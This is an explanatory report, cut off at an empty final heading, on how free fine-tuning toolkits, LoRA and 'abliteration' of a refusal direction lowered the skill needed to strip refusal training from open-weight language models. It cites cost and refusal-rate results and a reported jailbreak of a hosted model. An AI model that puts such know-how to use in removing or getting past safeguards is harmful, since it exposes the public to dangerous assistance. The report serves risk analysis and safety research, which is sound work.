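# How ready-made tools lowered the skill needed to remove safeguards from open-weight AI models

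## What is the safeguard in a downloadable model, and what skills does removing it involve?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the billions of numbers a computer uses to turn input text into a reply. Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released language models in this form. Before release, developers generally train such models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. People who have the weights can undo that training. The first people to do so needed a researcher's knowledge, but free software now does much of the work.

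The skill needed to remove safeguards matters because lack of skill is itself a protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, treats highly motivated attackers as a concern but adds that "many users will not have the skill or incentive" to remove safeguards from open-weight models. It does not estimate how many, and the number presumably depends on what software is available.

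### How a model comes to refuse

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is a useful example of a downloadable model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has about 117 billion weights, in a file of roughly 65 gigabytes that fits on a single data-centre graphics card. A smaller version with 21 billion weights runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, and anyone can download the result for free.

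In pre-training, a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it (trillions of word fragments, for gpt-oss), and picks up language, facts and reasoning along the way. Post-training then teaches it to behave like a cautious assistant. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated replies more likely (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). If raters score a polite refusal above a bomb recipe, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Developers also write prompts meant to trick the model and train it to resist them. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used a method called deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

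Training a model to refuse adjusts the same numbers that hold everything else it has learned, so the file contains no separate refusal component to delete. This training also erases little of the model's knowledge. A model trained to refuse questions about a poison may still contain the chemistry. Developers can limit the knowledge itself by filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training text, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity material for gpt-oss, but that is a different protection with different weaknesses. "Safeguard" here means only the trained tendency to refuse.

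### What stays on the company's servers

A hosted model, which customers use over the internet while the company keeps the weights, has more safeguards than a downloadable one. One example is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection for the public version, including training the model to decline requests and adding safeguards outside the model. The most important of these outside safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies and block those that appear dangerous. A blocked request goes to a less capable model instead.

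On June 12, 2026, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, apparently over a reported jailbreak (a way of prompting a model around its safeguards). Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In August Anthropic relaxed its biology classifier, which had been diverting too many harmless questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewrite cut those diversions by about 85%. Customers did not have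 to install anything for any of these changes. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days so that it can study attacks.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit its rate, spot odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads a model, the company can do none of these things to that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. When an update in April 2025 made the hosted GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI acknowledged this in advance in the model card, warning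 that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

After release, a developer can still get some indirect evidence of misuse by watching for abuse of comparable hosted models and examining the altered versions that people post publicly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that these signals do not close the gap in monitoring. Hosting sites can also take files down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier for casual users but a weak one for determined users, because copies remain elsewhere.

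The outside filters are not part of the downloaded file. A developer can publish a filter alongside its weights, which Casper and colleagues consider worthwhile, but they call such tools trivial for a downloader to disable. Someone who runs only the weights has no filter to disable. OpenAI tells businesses that use gpt-oss that they may have to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products. Whether an open-weight model has a filter therefore depends on who runs it. The same weights may run behind a strict filter at one company and on a student's desktop with only the model's own refusals as a safeguard.

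### Two routes and five parts

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals for a conversation, but it doesn't change the weights. Removing the safeguard changes the model itself or attaches an add-on with the same effect, and the result can be copied like any other file. The two main methods are fine-tuning and direct editing. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, often with LoRA, a technique that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. Direct editing, which hobbyists call abliteration, alters the weights so that the model can no longer express its "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity strongly linked to refusing.

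There is little dispute that safeguards can be removed. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and say that enough training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. How much effort removal takes is still an open question, and it helps to break the job into five parts.

1. **Choosing a method.** Somebody has to know that the two routes exist, which of them suits a given model, and what damage each may do. For the first people to try, this was research.
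2. **Writing the code.** A program has to load a very large file, change it, and save it in a form that other software can read. Mistakes here may leave the refusals in place, or leave a model that produces gibberish.
3. **Finding data.** Fine-tuning needs examples, which somebody must write, collect or generate. Direct editing needs no training set, so this part shrinks a good deal.
4. **Obtaining hardware.** This is mostly a matter of money. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts one H100 card at roughly $40,000 to buy, though people can also rent such cards. Some skill comes in when the job has to fit a machine that is slightly too small for it.
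5. **Checking the result.** Here there are two things to find out. One is compliance, whether the model now answers. The other is competence, whether its answers are correct and useful.

The last part is the easiest to skip. Anyone can test whether the model now complies by asking it something it used to refuse. It is much harder to tell whether the model is still competent, because a damaged model may still write fluently, and in a specialised field only a specialist will notice the errors. A beginner may therefore damage a model without realising it.

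Deskilling here means that software takes over one or more of these five parts. It need not take over all of them, so a program may write the code but still leave the user to do the checking. An AI coding assistant that produces a working script on request counts, as does a purpose-built tool. A fall in the price of graphics cards does not count, because it lowers the cost without changing what the user needs to know. Downloading a model that someone else has already altered is a separate case, because the downloader does none of the five parts.

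### A scale for skill

The five levels below are a scale for tracking how far each kind of tool has lowered the skill needed to remove safeguards. The scale was made for this report and has not been issued by any standards body. The people described in it are invented.

| Level | Example | Can do unaided | Gets stuck when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method developer | A doctoral student who studies how language models represent refusal | Devise a new way to remove it | Time or computing power runs out |
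| Machine-learning engineer | An employee who trains models for a medical-software firm | Turn a published paper into working code | No published method fits the model |
| Script adapter | A web developer who tinkers with models at weekends | Change someone else's script to suit another model | The method fails, and not just the code |
| Command-line user | An IT-support technician | Install a program and run it from typed instructions | An error appears that the instructions do not cover |
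| Ordinary user | An office worker who uses chatbots through an app | Download a program and click through its menus | Anything calls for a typed command |

The scale ranks people by what they can do without help, and tasks by the least skilled person who can finish them. If the technician can use a given program to take a model from refusing to answering, the task is now at the command-line level, however much mathematics the program contains. The boundaries between levels are not sharp, and a patient technician may become a script adapter within months.

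Of the other existing scales, the closest to what this report needs comes from Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University on who might misuse open models. It has five tiers of technical sophistication, from Basic (prompting a model through an ordinary interface) to Pioneer (breaking new ground), and places both fine-tuning and abliteration in Expert, the second-highest tier. This is a sensible way to sort activities, but it assigns each one a fixed skill level, and this report asks whether the skill required has fallen. If a technician can carry out abliteration with one typed line, the activity no longer shows expertise. Zhang calls the tiers a heuristic and built them for a different purpose, to help developers decide what kind of attacker a safety test should imitate.

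Zhang drew in turn on STIX, a standard vocabulary that security teams use to label known attackers. It has seven grades of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic", starting with people who use existing tools without understanding them. That starting point suits a report on ready-made tools, though STIX isn't specific to AI models. RAND, the American research institute, has a five-step scale for groups that might steal a company's weights, and each step combines several factors, such as skill, time and money. One step, for example, is a single person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000.

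### Why money and time need separate columns

Bundling these ingredients together hides a change in any one of them. Working out a new way to remove a safeguard may need only modest hardware, but it takes an understanding that few people have. Using a finished tool takes little skill, but the computing power is expensive if the model is far too large for any home computer. Calling both jobs "moderately difficult" would be true in a way, but it would obscure the difference in what they require.

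Company safety policies are often unclear about this. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' policies and found labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" without definitions. One exception was Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, whose policy describes an attacker with the ability of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing.

Security engineers have long scored the expertise and time an attack requires separately, then added the scores together. Under the ISO/IEC 18045 standard, as described in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), an attack scores 0 for expertise if a layman could manage it, 3 if it takes a proficient person and 6 if it takes an expert. It scores 0 for time if it takes up to a day and 4 if it takes up to a month. An expert's single day therefore totals 6, and a proficient person's month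 totals 7. These similar totals may be harmless when rating a car's defences, but they obscure a large difference in how many people could carry out the attack, because there are surely far more proficient people with a free month than there are experts. The point values are also conventions that vary between scales. Up to six months of work scores 10 in that paper and 17 in the example scale used in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026).

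The latter work also describes what happens when somebody publishes an attack on a piece of car hardware. The first attacker needed weeks or months to study the component, but later attackers can follow the published procedure, though they still need the same equipment. The scores for time and expertise can fall by as much as 16 points combined. A published script for removing refusals should similarly spare the next person the research, though they would still have to pay for the graphics card.

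Money and time can partly substitute for skill, as two of Zhang's worked examples show. One is a radicalised microbiology researcher working alone with less than $1,000 and between one and six months. The other is a criminal group of five with at least $50,000 and no more than a week. Zhang rates both below the tier of actors who edit weights, but the researcher has time to learn how, and the group could pay somebody who already knows. A tool that removes the need for this skill saves each of them some trouble. It makes a larger difference to someone who has neither the time nor the money and would probably have given up without it.

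## What do fine-tuning toolkits do for people who cannot write training code?

Axolotl, LLaMA-Factory and Unsloth are free programs that fine-tune models for people who would otherwise have to write the training code themselves. The user supplies a model and examples, chooses a few settings, and gets back a changed model. The programs' makers built them for general use, and most people use them for purposes unrelated to safeguards.

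Fine-tuning toolkits replace code that is fiddly to write. The code has to load the model, split the examples into word fragments, compare the model's predictions with the replies in the examples, and adjust the weights to make those replies more likely. It repeats the comparison and adjustment many times, then saves the result. Models also differ in how they mark where the user's words end and the model's reply begins. Code that gets this wrong may finish without an error message and still spoil the model.

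Two pieces of research, LoRA and low-precision training, made it possible to fine-tune a model on a single graphics card. If training had still needed a room full of computers, a ready-made program would not have helped many people.

### The arithmetic of LoRA

A language model's weights are numbers arranged in large grids called matrices. A typical matrix might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. When the model runs, the computer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by the matrix to produce a new list of the same length. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the matrix.

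Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix, W, and trained two small matrices alongside it. The first, A, reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 8. The second, B, expands those 8 back to 4,096, and the computer adds them to the original output. For an input x, the output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx. B starts as all zeros, so the output is unchanged at first.

The 8 is called the rank. Each thin matrix holds 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so the two together hold 65,536, or 0.39% of the 16.8 million in the full grid. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for this count as the rank multiplied by the sum of the input and output sizes, so doubling the rank doubles the size of the add-on.

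Passing everything through 8 numbers limits what the add-on can do. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change needed to adapt a model is much simpler than the model itself. Their tests supported this, with LoRA generally doing as well as full fine-tuning or better. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and matrices 12,288 numbers wide, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

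LoRA cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000, but the memory needed for training fell only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the weights that LoRA leaves frozen still have to be in memory. Training software normally keeps running averages for every weight it adjusts, and LoRA saves memory by not needing them for the frozen weights.

The file that fine-tuning produces can be much smaller than the model itself. In one set-up, Hu and colleagues could save an adapted GPT-3 as a 35-megabyte add-on instead of another 350-gigabyte model. Anyone with the original model can attach such a file, or merge it permanently into the weights so that the model runs no slower than before. Because the files are small, variants are easy to share, whatever their purpose.

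### How training came to fit on a home computer

The frozen weights still took up a lot of memory. Computers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Storing it in 4 bits takes a quarter of the space but leaves only 16 possible values, so every weight has to be rounded to one of them. People were already running compressed models, but attempts to train them in that form failed.

Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, got round this by keeping the frozen weights in 4 bits and expanding them to 16 only when a calculation needed them. The LoRA add-on, the only part being trained, stayed at 16 bits. They also spaced the 16 values that 4 bits can represent to match the distribution of the weights, most of which are close to zero, so that rounding lost less information.

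Full fine-tuning of a model with 65 billion weights had needed more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory. The QLoRA fine-tuning method needed less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional graphics card, and matched the results of 16-bit training. The QLoRA team's second-best chatbot took under 12 hours to train on a single consumer card.

An ordinary gaming computer can have enough memory to fine-tune a smaller model. *LlamaFactory* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured peak memory while training a model with 7 billion weights. Full fine-tuning took 38.7 gigabytes, LoRA took 16.3, and LoRA with 4-bit storage took 7.5.

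Cheaper hardware also removed some of the skilled work in this case, although lower hardware costs don't count as deskilling in themselves. Splitting a training job across many GPUs takes specialist knowledge that people don't need when the job fits on one.

### From training scripts to a desktop app

Axolotl, which dates from 2023, replaces the training script with a settings file, a short text document that names the model, the examples and the training method. An early release already worked this way. VIPS's *Axolotl*, an introduction for engineering students, calls it a favourite among people who build open models.

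*A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework* describes Axolotl's October 2026 release, in which a single settings file now covers the work from preparing the training examples through training and evaluation to running the finished model. Beginners can start from an example file that already works. The package also includes documentation written for AI coding agents, such as Claude Code and Copilot. An agent can read this documentation and write the settings file, so the user may not have to. Installation still requires typed commands, though an agent can presumably help with those too.

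LLaMA-Factory, from Beihang University in China, lets users run training software through a web page. The user fills in forms, reviews the examples on screen, presses a button and watches a chart of the training. Zheng and colleagues supplied recommended values for most of the settings, and the program picks the right conversation format for each type of model from dozens of built-in options.

Fine-tuning toolkits also spare users from needing some research knowledge. Dettmers and colleagues, for example, found that the usual practice of attaching LoRA add-ons to only some parts of a model gave worse results than full fine-tuning, and that attaching them more widely closed the gap. LLaMA-Factory does this automatically, so its users benefit even if they don't know about the finding.

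LLaMA Factory now advertises "zero-code" fine-tuning of more than 100 models, according to its *Unified Efficient Fine-Tuning of 100+ LLMs*. Users can avoid writing code, but they still have some set-up to do. NVIDIA's *LLaMA Factory*, a tutorial for one of the company's machines, is written for readers who already have Python and other developer tools installed. It also covers formatting data and adjusting settings when the graphics card runs short of memory.

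Unsloth began in 2023 as a way to speed up training and reduce its memory use, and LLaMA-Factory uses some of its code for that purpose. Unsloth advertises training at twice the speed with 70% less memory and no loss of accuracy. It lists memory savings of 20% to 80% for individual models.

Unsloth's bigger contribution to lowering the skill needed may be its notebooks. A notebook is a web document that mixes explanations with blocks of working code. The user adds a dataset and runs the blocks in order, often on a remote computer. Unsloth had 120 notebooks, many of them free to run, according to its release notes, *February 2026* (2026).

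Unsloth has since made coding even less necessary. By March it had a web interface, and Unsloth's *March 2026* (2026) lists changes that help beginners, such as better tooltips and training defaults. By November there was a desktop app for Windows, macOS and Linux that people install like any other program. It can also turn PDFs, spreadsheets and Word documents into training examples.

The table sets these features against the five parts of removing a safeguard.

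| Part of the task | Axolotl | LLaMA-Factory | Unsloth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a method | Example settings files to start from | Recommended values for most settings | Ready-made notebooks for particular jobs |
| Writing the code | A settings file replaces it | Web forms replace it | An app, web interface or notebook replaces it |
| Finding data | Loads and converts the user's examples | Loads, converts and previews the user's examples | Can also build examples from the user's documents |
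| Obtaining hardware | Needs less memory; can start jobs on rented machines | Needs less memory; has a free online version | Needs less memory; has free online notebooks |
| Checking the result | Has a general evaluation step | Knowledge tests, text-similarity scores and chat | Chat with the finished model |

Only the second row is close to complete. Toolkits help users choose among fine-tuning methods, but not decide whether fine-tuning or direct editing would work better, or predict what either might do to the model. Their help with data is mostly limited to formatting. Even the feature that builds examples from documents requires the user to have the right documents.

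### What people mostly use them for

Businesses want models adapted to their products, their house style or a language that the original developer neglected. LLaMA-Factory lists Amazon, NVIDIA and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud business) among its users. Red Hat's *Axolotl meets LLM Compressor* (2025) presents Axolotl as part of a way for companies to train models on their own data and make them cheaper to run. Zheng and colleagues tested LLaMA-Factory on medical abstracts, news summaries and advertising copy.

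Fine-tuning is also an ordinary part of sharing open models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models. They describe a growing group of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Models deliberately stripped of safeguards number in the thousands, so they are a small part of this activity.

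Nothing in the software separates the two uses, because it performs the same arithmetic whether the examples are replies to customers or answers to harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues address misuse in their paper by saying that users must follow the licence of the model they are training. A licence may matter to a company with lawyers, but it doesn't stop somebody from training a model on a home computer.

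### How little training it took

Two papers published in October 2023 showed that safeguards held up poorly under fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) worked with a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune online.

The researchers wrote a test of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Another model, GPT-4, scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harm. The figures below are the share of replies that scored 5, before and after training.

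| Training examples | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 0.3% to 50.0% | 1.8% to 88.8% |
| One hundred harmful examples | 0.3% to 80.0% | 1.8% to 91.8% |
| A standard set of ordinary instructions | 0.3% to 16.1% | 5.5% to 31.8% |

Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20. OpenAI's service ran the training, and they could adjust only the number of passes through the examples. The experiment resembled using a toolkit because nobody on the team had to write training code for it. Their main tests on Llama 2 used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.

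Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, combined LoRA with low-precision storage to fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. The work cost under $200, including generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the altered version refused 5.

They also tested the model's general knowledge and common-sense reasoning to see whether the training had damaged it. Both scores rose by about one percentage point, which is too little to mean much but suggests that the model still worked. Neither test measured the quality of its answers to the harmful questions. A person read every reply, but did so to count refusals that the automatic check had missed.

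These experiments are much better evidence about cost than about skill. The researchers who ran them knew how to choose examples and build a test, and neither team tested whether a beginner could do the work. Lermen and colleagues withheld their altered model, their training examples and the details of their method so that others could not easily copy them. Anyone repeating the work would have had to redo the parts that toolkits help with least.

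*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that the computing time needed to remove a safeguard fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It also notes that one person can pass the resulting add-on to others as a small file.

### Losing a safeguard by accident

The last row of the table shows that Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safeguards by training it on a widely used collection of instruction-following examples, even though they added nothing harmful. Two other ordinary collections also weakened Llama 2's safeguards. After training, 12.1% of its replies got the worst score with one collection and 18.8% with the other.

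Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something new. Or training it to be as helpful as possible may conflict with its training to refuse, since a refusal is an unhelpful reply.

A third possibility is that ordinary training datasets contain some harmful examples. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found such examples in the data used to train models that handle both images and text. Removing them and retraining restored only part of the lost safety, so they seem to explain only some of the damage.

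The same paper found that LoRA weakened safeguards more than full fine-tuning did on identical data, which is surprising because LoRA changes far fewer parameters. The paper attributes this to LoRA learning more readily from small amounts of data, including harmful data. Removing the harmful examples closed the gap. LoRA is also the method that somebody with one graphics card is most likely to use.

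Accidental loss of safeguards matters because it can happen even to people who don't know the safeguards exist. A teacher might fine-tune a model to help teenagers with their homework, knowing that the developer trained it to refuse harmful requests and reasonably assuming that it still does. Qi and colleagues give a similar example. The worry is that a pupil may be the first to discover the change.

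The toolkit's own tests may not reveal a weakened safeguard. For LLaMA-Factory, Zheng and colleagues list multiple-choice knowledge tests and scores for how closely the model's text resembles a reference answer. Lermen and colleagues' model lost nearly all its refusals while its general scores stayed the same, so a model with a much weaker safeguard could do well on tests like these. To detect the problem, the teacher would have to think of asking the model harmful questions.

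An accident of this kind is not much use to somebody who wants to remove the safeguard. Llama 2 gave the most harmful kind of reply about one time in six after ordinary training, compared with four times in five after training on a hundred harmful examples. But accidents make it harder to judge intent from the models on hosting sites, because a fine-tuned model that answers harmful requests may come from somebody who never meant to weaken its safeguards.

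Toolkits could make such accidents rarer. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training more aggressively than the official guidance recommended weakened safeguards more, so sensible default settings probably give beginners some protection. The researchers also suggested that open-source trainers mix in examples of refusals by default. In their experiments, this reduced the loss of safeguards but did not prevent it. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, 2024) proposed a small patch to LoRA with the same aim.

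### Do beginners really train models?

The best evidence that beginners actually use these programs comes from image generators, where people use LoRA to teach a model to draw a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing site Civitai, 80% of which were also tagged as LoRA. People had downloaded the celebrity models almost 15 million times. The researchers also examined about 2,000 models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face more closely, and found that 96% depicted women, with no sign that the subjects had consented.

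The uploads came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 models, but 1,397 accounts, almost half, shared just one, as one would expect if many of the makers were amateurs trying something out. Makers often said they had used as few as 20 pictures, and according to one video tutorial, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could produce a result in 15 minutes.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that making such a model now takes little expertise. They inferred this from the tutorials, the makers' descriptions and the number of models, without measuring anyone's skill. An account with one upload might belong to a professional, and the figures leave out everyone who tried and gave up.

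Even if most of the makers were beginners, image models are only partly comparable to language models. Anyone can collect a folder of photographs to train an image model, and anyone can judge whether the resulting picture resembles the person. The study is therefore decent evidence that having to write code no longer stops amateurs, but little evidence of how well they would prepare data and check results for a model that produces text.

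### Where the toolkits sit on the skill scale

Before toolkits, fine-tuning a large language model took the skills of a machine-learning engineer. With Axolotl, the command-line user can do an ordinary training run, at least if it resembles one of the supplied examples. LLaMA-Factory requires the same level of skill, because somebody has to install it before the web page appears. Unsloth's desktop app requires less, and the office worker on the scale could probably complete a training run with it.

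A user can complete a training run without removing the model's safeguards. If the model still refuses requests or comes out damaged, the user has to work out whether the examples, the settings or the model caused the problem, and the instructions are unlikely to cover this. The whole job therefore seems to require the skill of a script adapter, one level below an engineer. This is a judgement, since none of these studies observed beginners attempting it.

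The user still has to choose the training examples, which determine what the model learns. A toolkit can format them but can't tell which ones suit the user's purpose. A larger set doesn't make up for poor choices. Dettmers and colleagues got a better chatbot from 9,000 good examples than from a collection of 450,000. Removing a safeguard takes far fewer than 9,000, so the work is mainly in knowing what to include. If someone else publishes a suitable set, the user is spared that work as well as the coding.

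Toolkits are less help with checking the finished model. The chart that a toolkit draws during training shows the model's replies getting closer to the examples, which can happen even if the model is getting worse at everything else. General tests help only partly. Dettmers and colleagues found that a high score on a standard knowledge test did not mean that a model would do well as a chatbot, or vice versa. Judging the answers themselves takes knowledge of the subject, which a beginner who turned to the model for expertise usually won't have.

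## How did a research finding become a community script within weeks?

Direct editing, the other route to removing a safeguard, came out of research into what happens inside a chat model when it refuses a request. A small team in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains AI safety researchers, began the work in the winter of 2023–24. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso ran the experiments, and Neel Nanda supervised. They worked in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

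Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) first looked for a "refusal circuit", the particular components that together produce a refusal. They report in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that they found its rough outlines but learned little from them. While a model processes a request, it holds its working information as long lists of numbers, called activations. The team's next, simpler idea was that many different harmful requests might all push those numbers in the same direction, and that this push might put the model into a refusing state.

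### What suppressing and adding the direction did

If the idea was right, suppressing the direction should stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The team tested the first prediction on 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud and malware, and the second on 128 ordinary requests. Both predictions were correct. With the direction added, one model refused to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

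In June, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published the full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They reported the same pattern in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (weights), and said that removing the direction had little effect on the models' other abilities.

The book list is useful evidence because the team could have stopped refusals simply by damaging the models. Damage would not explain why adding the same direction produced refusals where there had been none.

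The team tested whether the model complied with harmful requests by searching its replies for stock refusal phrases, such as apologies, and by using another AI model to judge whether each reply was harmful. Neither check shows whether a harmful answer would work. The post includes part of a reply to a request for a bomb-making tutorial. The excerpt is too general to be of much use, even though the team says it cherry-picked its examples.

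Other researchers were interested because the result was simple and easy to see. Interpretability researchers often worry that they have fooled themselves into finding a meaningless pattern, but a model that suddenly refuses to recommend books is harder to dismiss. In a later comment under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Nanda wrote that the paper had over 400 citations, and that for a time people often named it when asked what had drawn them into the field.

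The underlying idea predated the work of Arditi and colleagues. Zou and colleagues had extracted "harmfulness" directions from a chat model in 2023. Another researcher, Nina Rimsky, had tried to steer a model away from refusing, but this did not work for open-ended replies. Arditi and colleagues got it to work across several families of models and showed that the change could be made permanent by editing the weights, with no further training. The day after posting their finding, they added a section on earlier work in response to a complaint about missing credit.

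### Taking one direction out of a vector

The geometry behind "removing a direction" can be drawn on squared paper. A vector is a list of numbers, and a list of two numbers describes an arrow. For example, (5, 5) runs five squares right and five squares up. A direction is an arrow of length 1, such as (0.6, 0.8).

Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives how far the first arrow reaches along this direction: 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The part of the arrow that lies along the direction is therefore 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it from (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6). The same calculation on this remainder gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so no part of it lies along the direction, and the two are at right angles.

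A different arrow, (2.6, 1.8), reaches only 3 along the direction. The part to remove is (1.8, 2.4), which again leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two arrows differed only in how far they reached along the direction, so the subtraction makes them identical. If that difference separated "refuse this" from "answer this", the subtraction has removed the distinction.

An arrow drawn on paper has only two dimensions, so removing one is drastic. Removing one direction from a model's list of 4,096 numbers leaves 4,095 dimensions untouched, which helps explain how a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities.

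### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues called what they had found the "refusal direction" for convenience, but said that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. They did not know how a model computes it from a request, or whether the pattern would hold in future models.

Later researchers have disputed the "single" in the title. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found many directions that control refusal. In two dimensions, these directions would fill the wedge between two arrows drawn from the same point, and every arrow in the wedge would have the same effect. The researchers call these wedges cones, and they found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

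A cone could still be a single mechanism that responds to several similar pushes. To check, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that can each be suppressed without changing the strength of the others. Directions at right angles can fail this test, because later stages of a model can mix what earlier stages kept separate. The team found several that passed. Each reduced refusals on its own, though those found later had less effect. In one small model, suppressing several at once had more effect than suppressing one, as one would expect if they had different functions.

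Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a request is too vague to answer or asks a chatbot to do something that needs a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that a typical pair lay between 53 and 66 degrees apart. Yet adding any one of them had almost the same effect of making the model refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One led to replies about not being human, and another to curt expressions of confusion.

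Suppression had a less uniform effect. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds fell sharply, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. They attribute this to the different kinds of refusal having both a common core and features of their own. They tested three models with between 7 and 9 billion weights and make no claim about much larger ones.

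Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate. *Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a direction for each and concluded that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. However, *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that the refusal direction carries over between the 14 languages it studied, which suggests that the direction is fairly general.

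The single-direction account is probably too simple. But suppressing one direction can stop most safety refusals even if others contribute, so hobbyists could write a working script from an incomplete theory.

### Forty-seven days

The team published its findings on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and called the post a preview of a coming paper. The post included a notebook that demonstrated the method.

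| Date in 2024 | Days after the post | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April | 0 | The team publishes the forum post and notebook |
| 11 May | 14 | A follow-up post applies the method to an AI agent |
| 13 June | 47 | A public tutorial appears on Hugging Face |
| 17 June | 51 | The team puts the full paper on arXiv, a site for research papers |
| 26 July | 90 | A blogger reports about 500 altered models on Hugging Face |

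Hobbyists wrote and shared their own code in the weeks after the post. They called the method "abliteration", presumably a blend of "obliterate" and "ablate", the researchers' word for suppressing a component. By the time the full paper came out, anyone could already follow a tutorial on Hugging Face.

The people who turned the finding into a community technique did not need the paper, because they had a short description, working code and each other's improvements. Formal publication took even longer. The team was still revising the paper on 30 October, and it appeared at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, that year. The conference's reviewers could not have held the technique back, whatever they thought about the risks.

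The July count comes from *Abliterating Refusal and Code LLMs* (2024), whose author was surprised that Meta's paper on its new Llama 3.1 models did not discuss the problem. Nanda later put the number of models with "abliterated" in the name at about 5,000. Both figures count files, and one person can upload many, so they show that the technique caught on but don't measure how many people could use it.

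Fine-tuning took longer to become this accessible, with about two years between LoRA and Axolotl. The comparison is a little unfair, because a training program has far more to do than a script that edits weights once. But the script's simplicity is also much of the reason this finding spread so fast. The method was short enough for one person to rewrite, and the notebook gave them a starting point.

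### What the scripts took over

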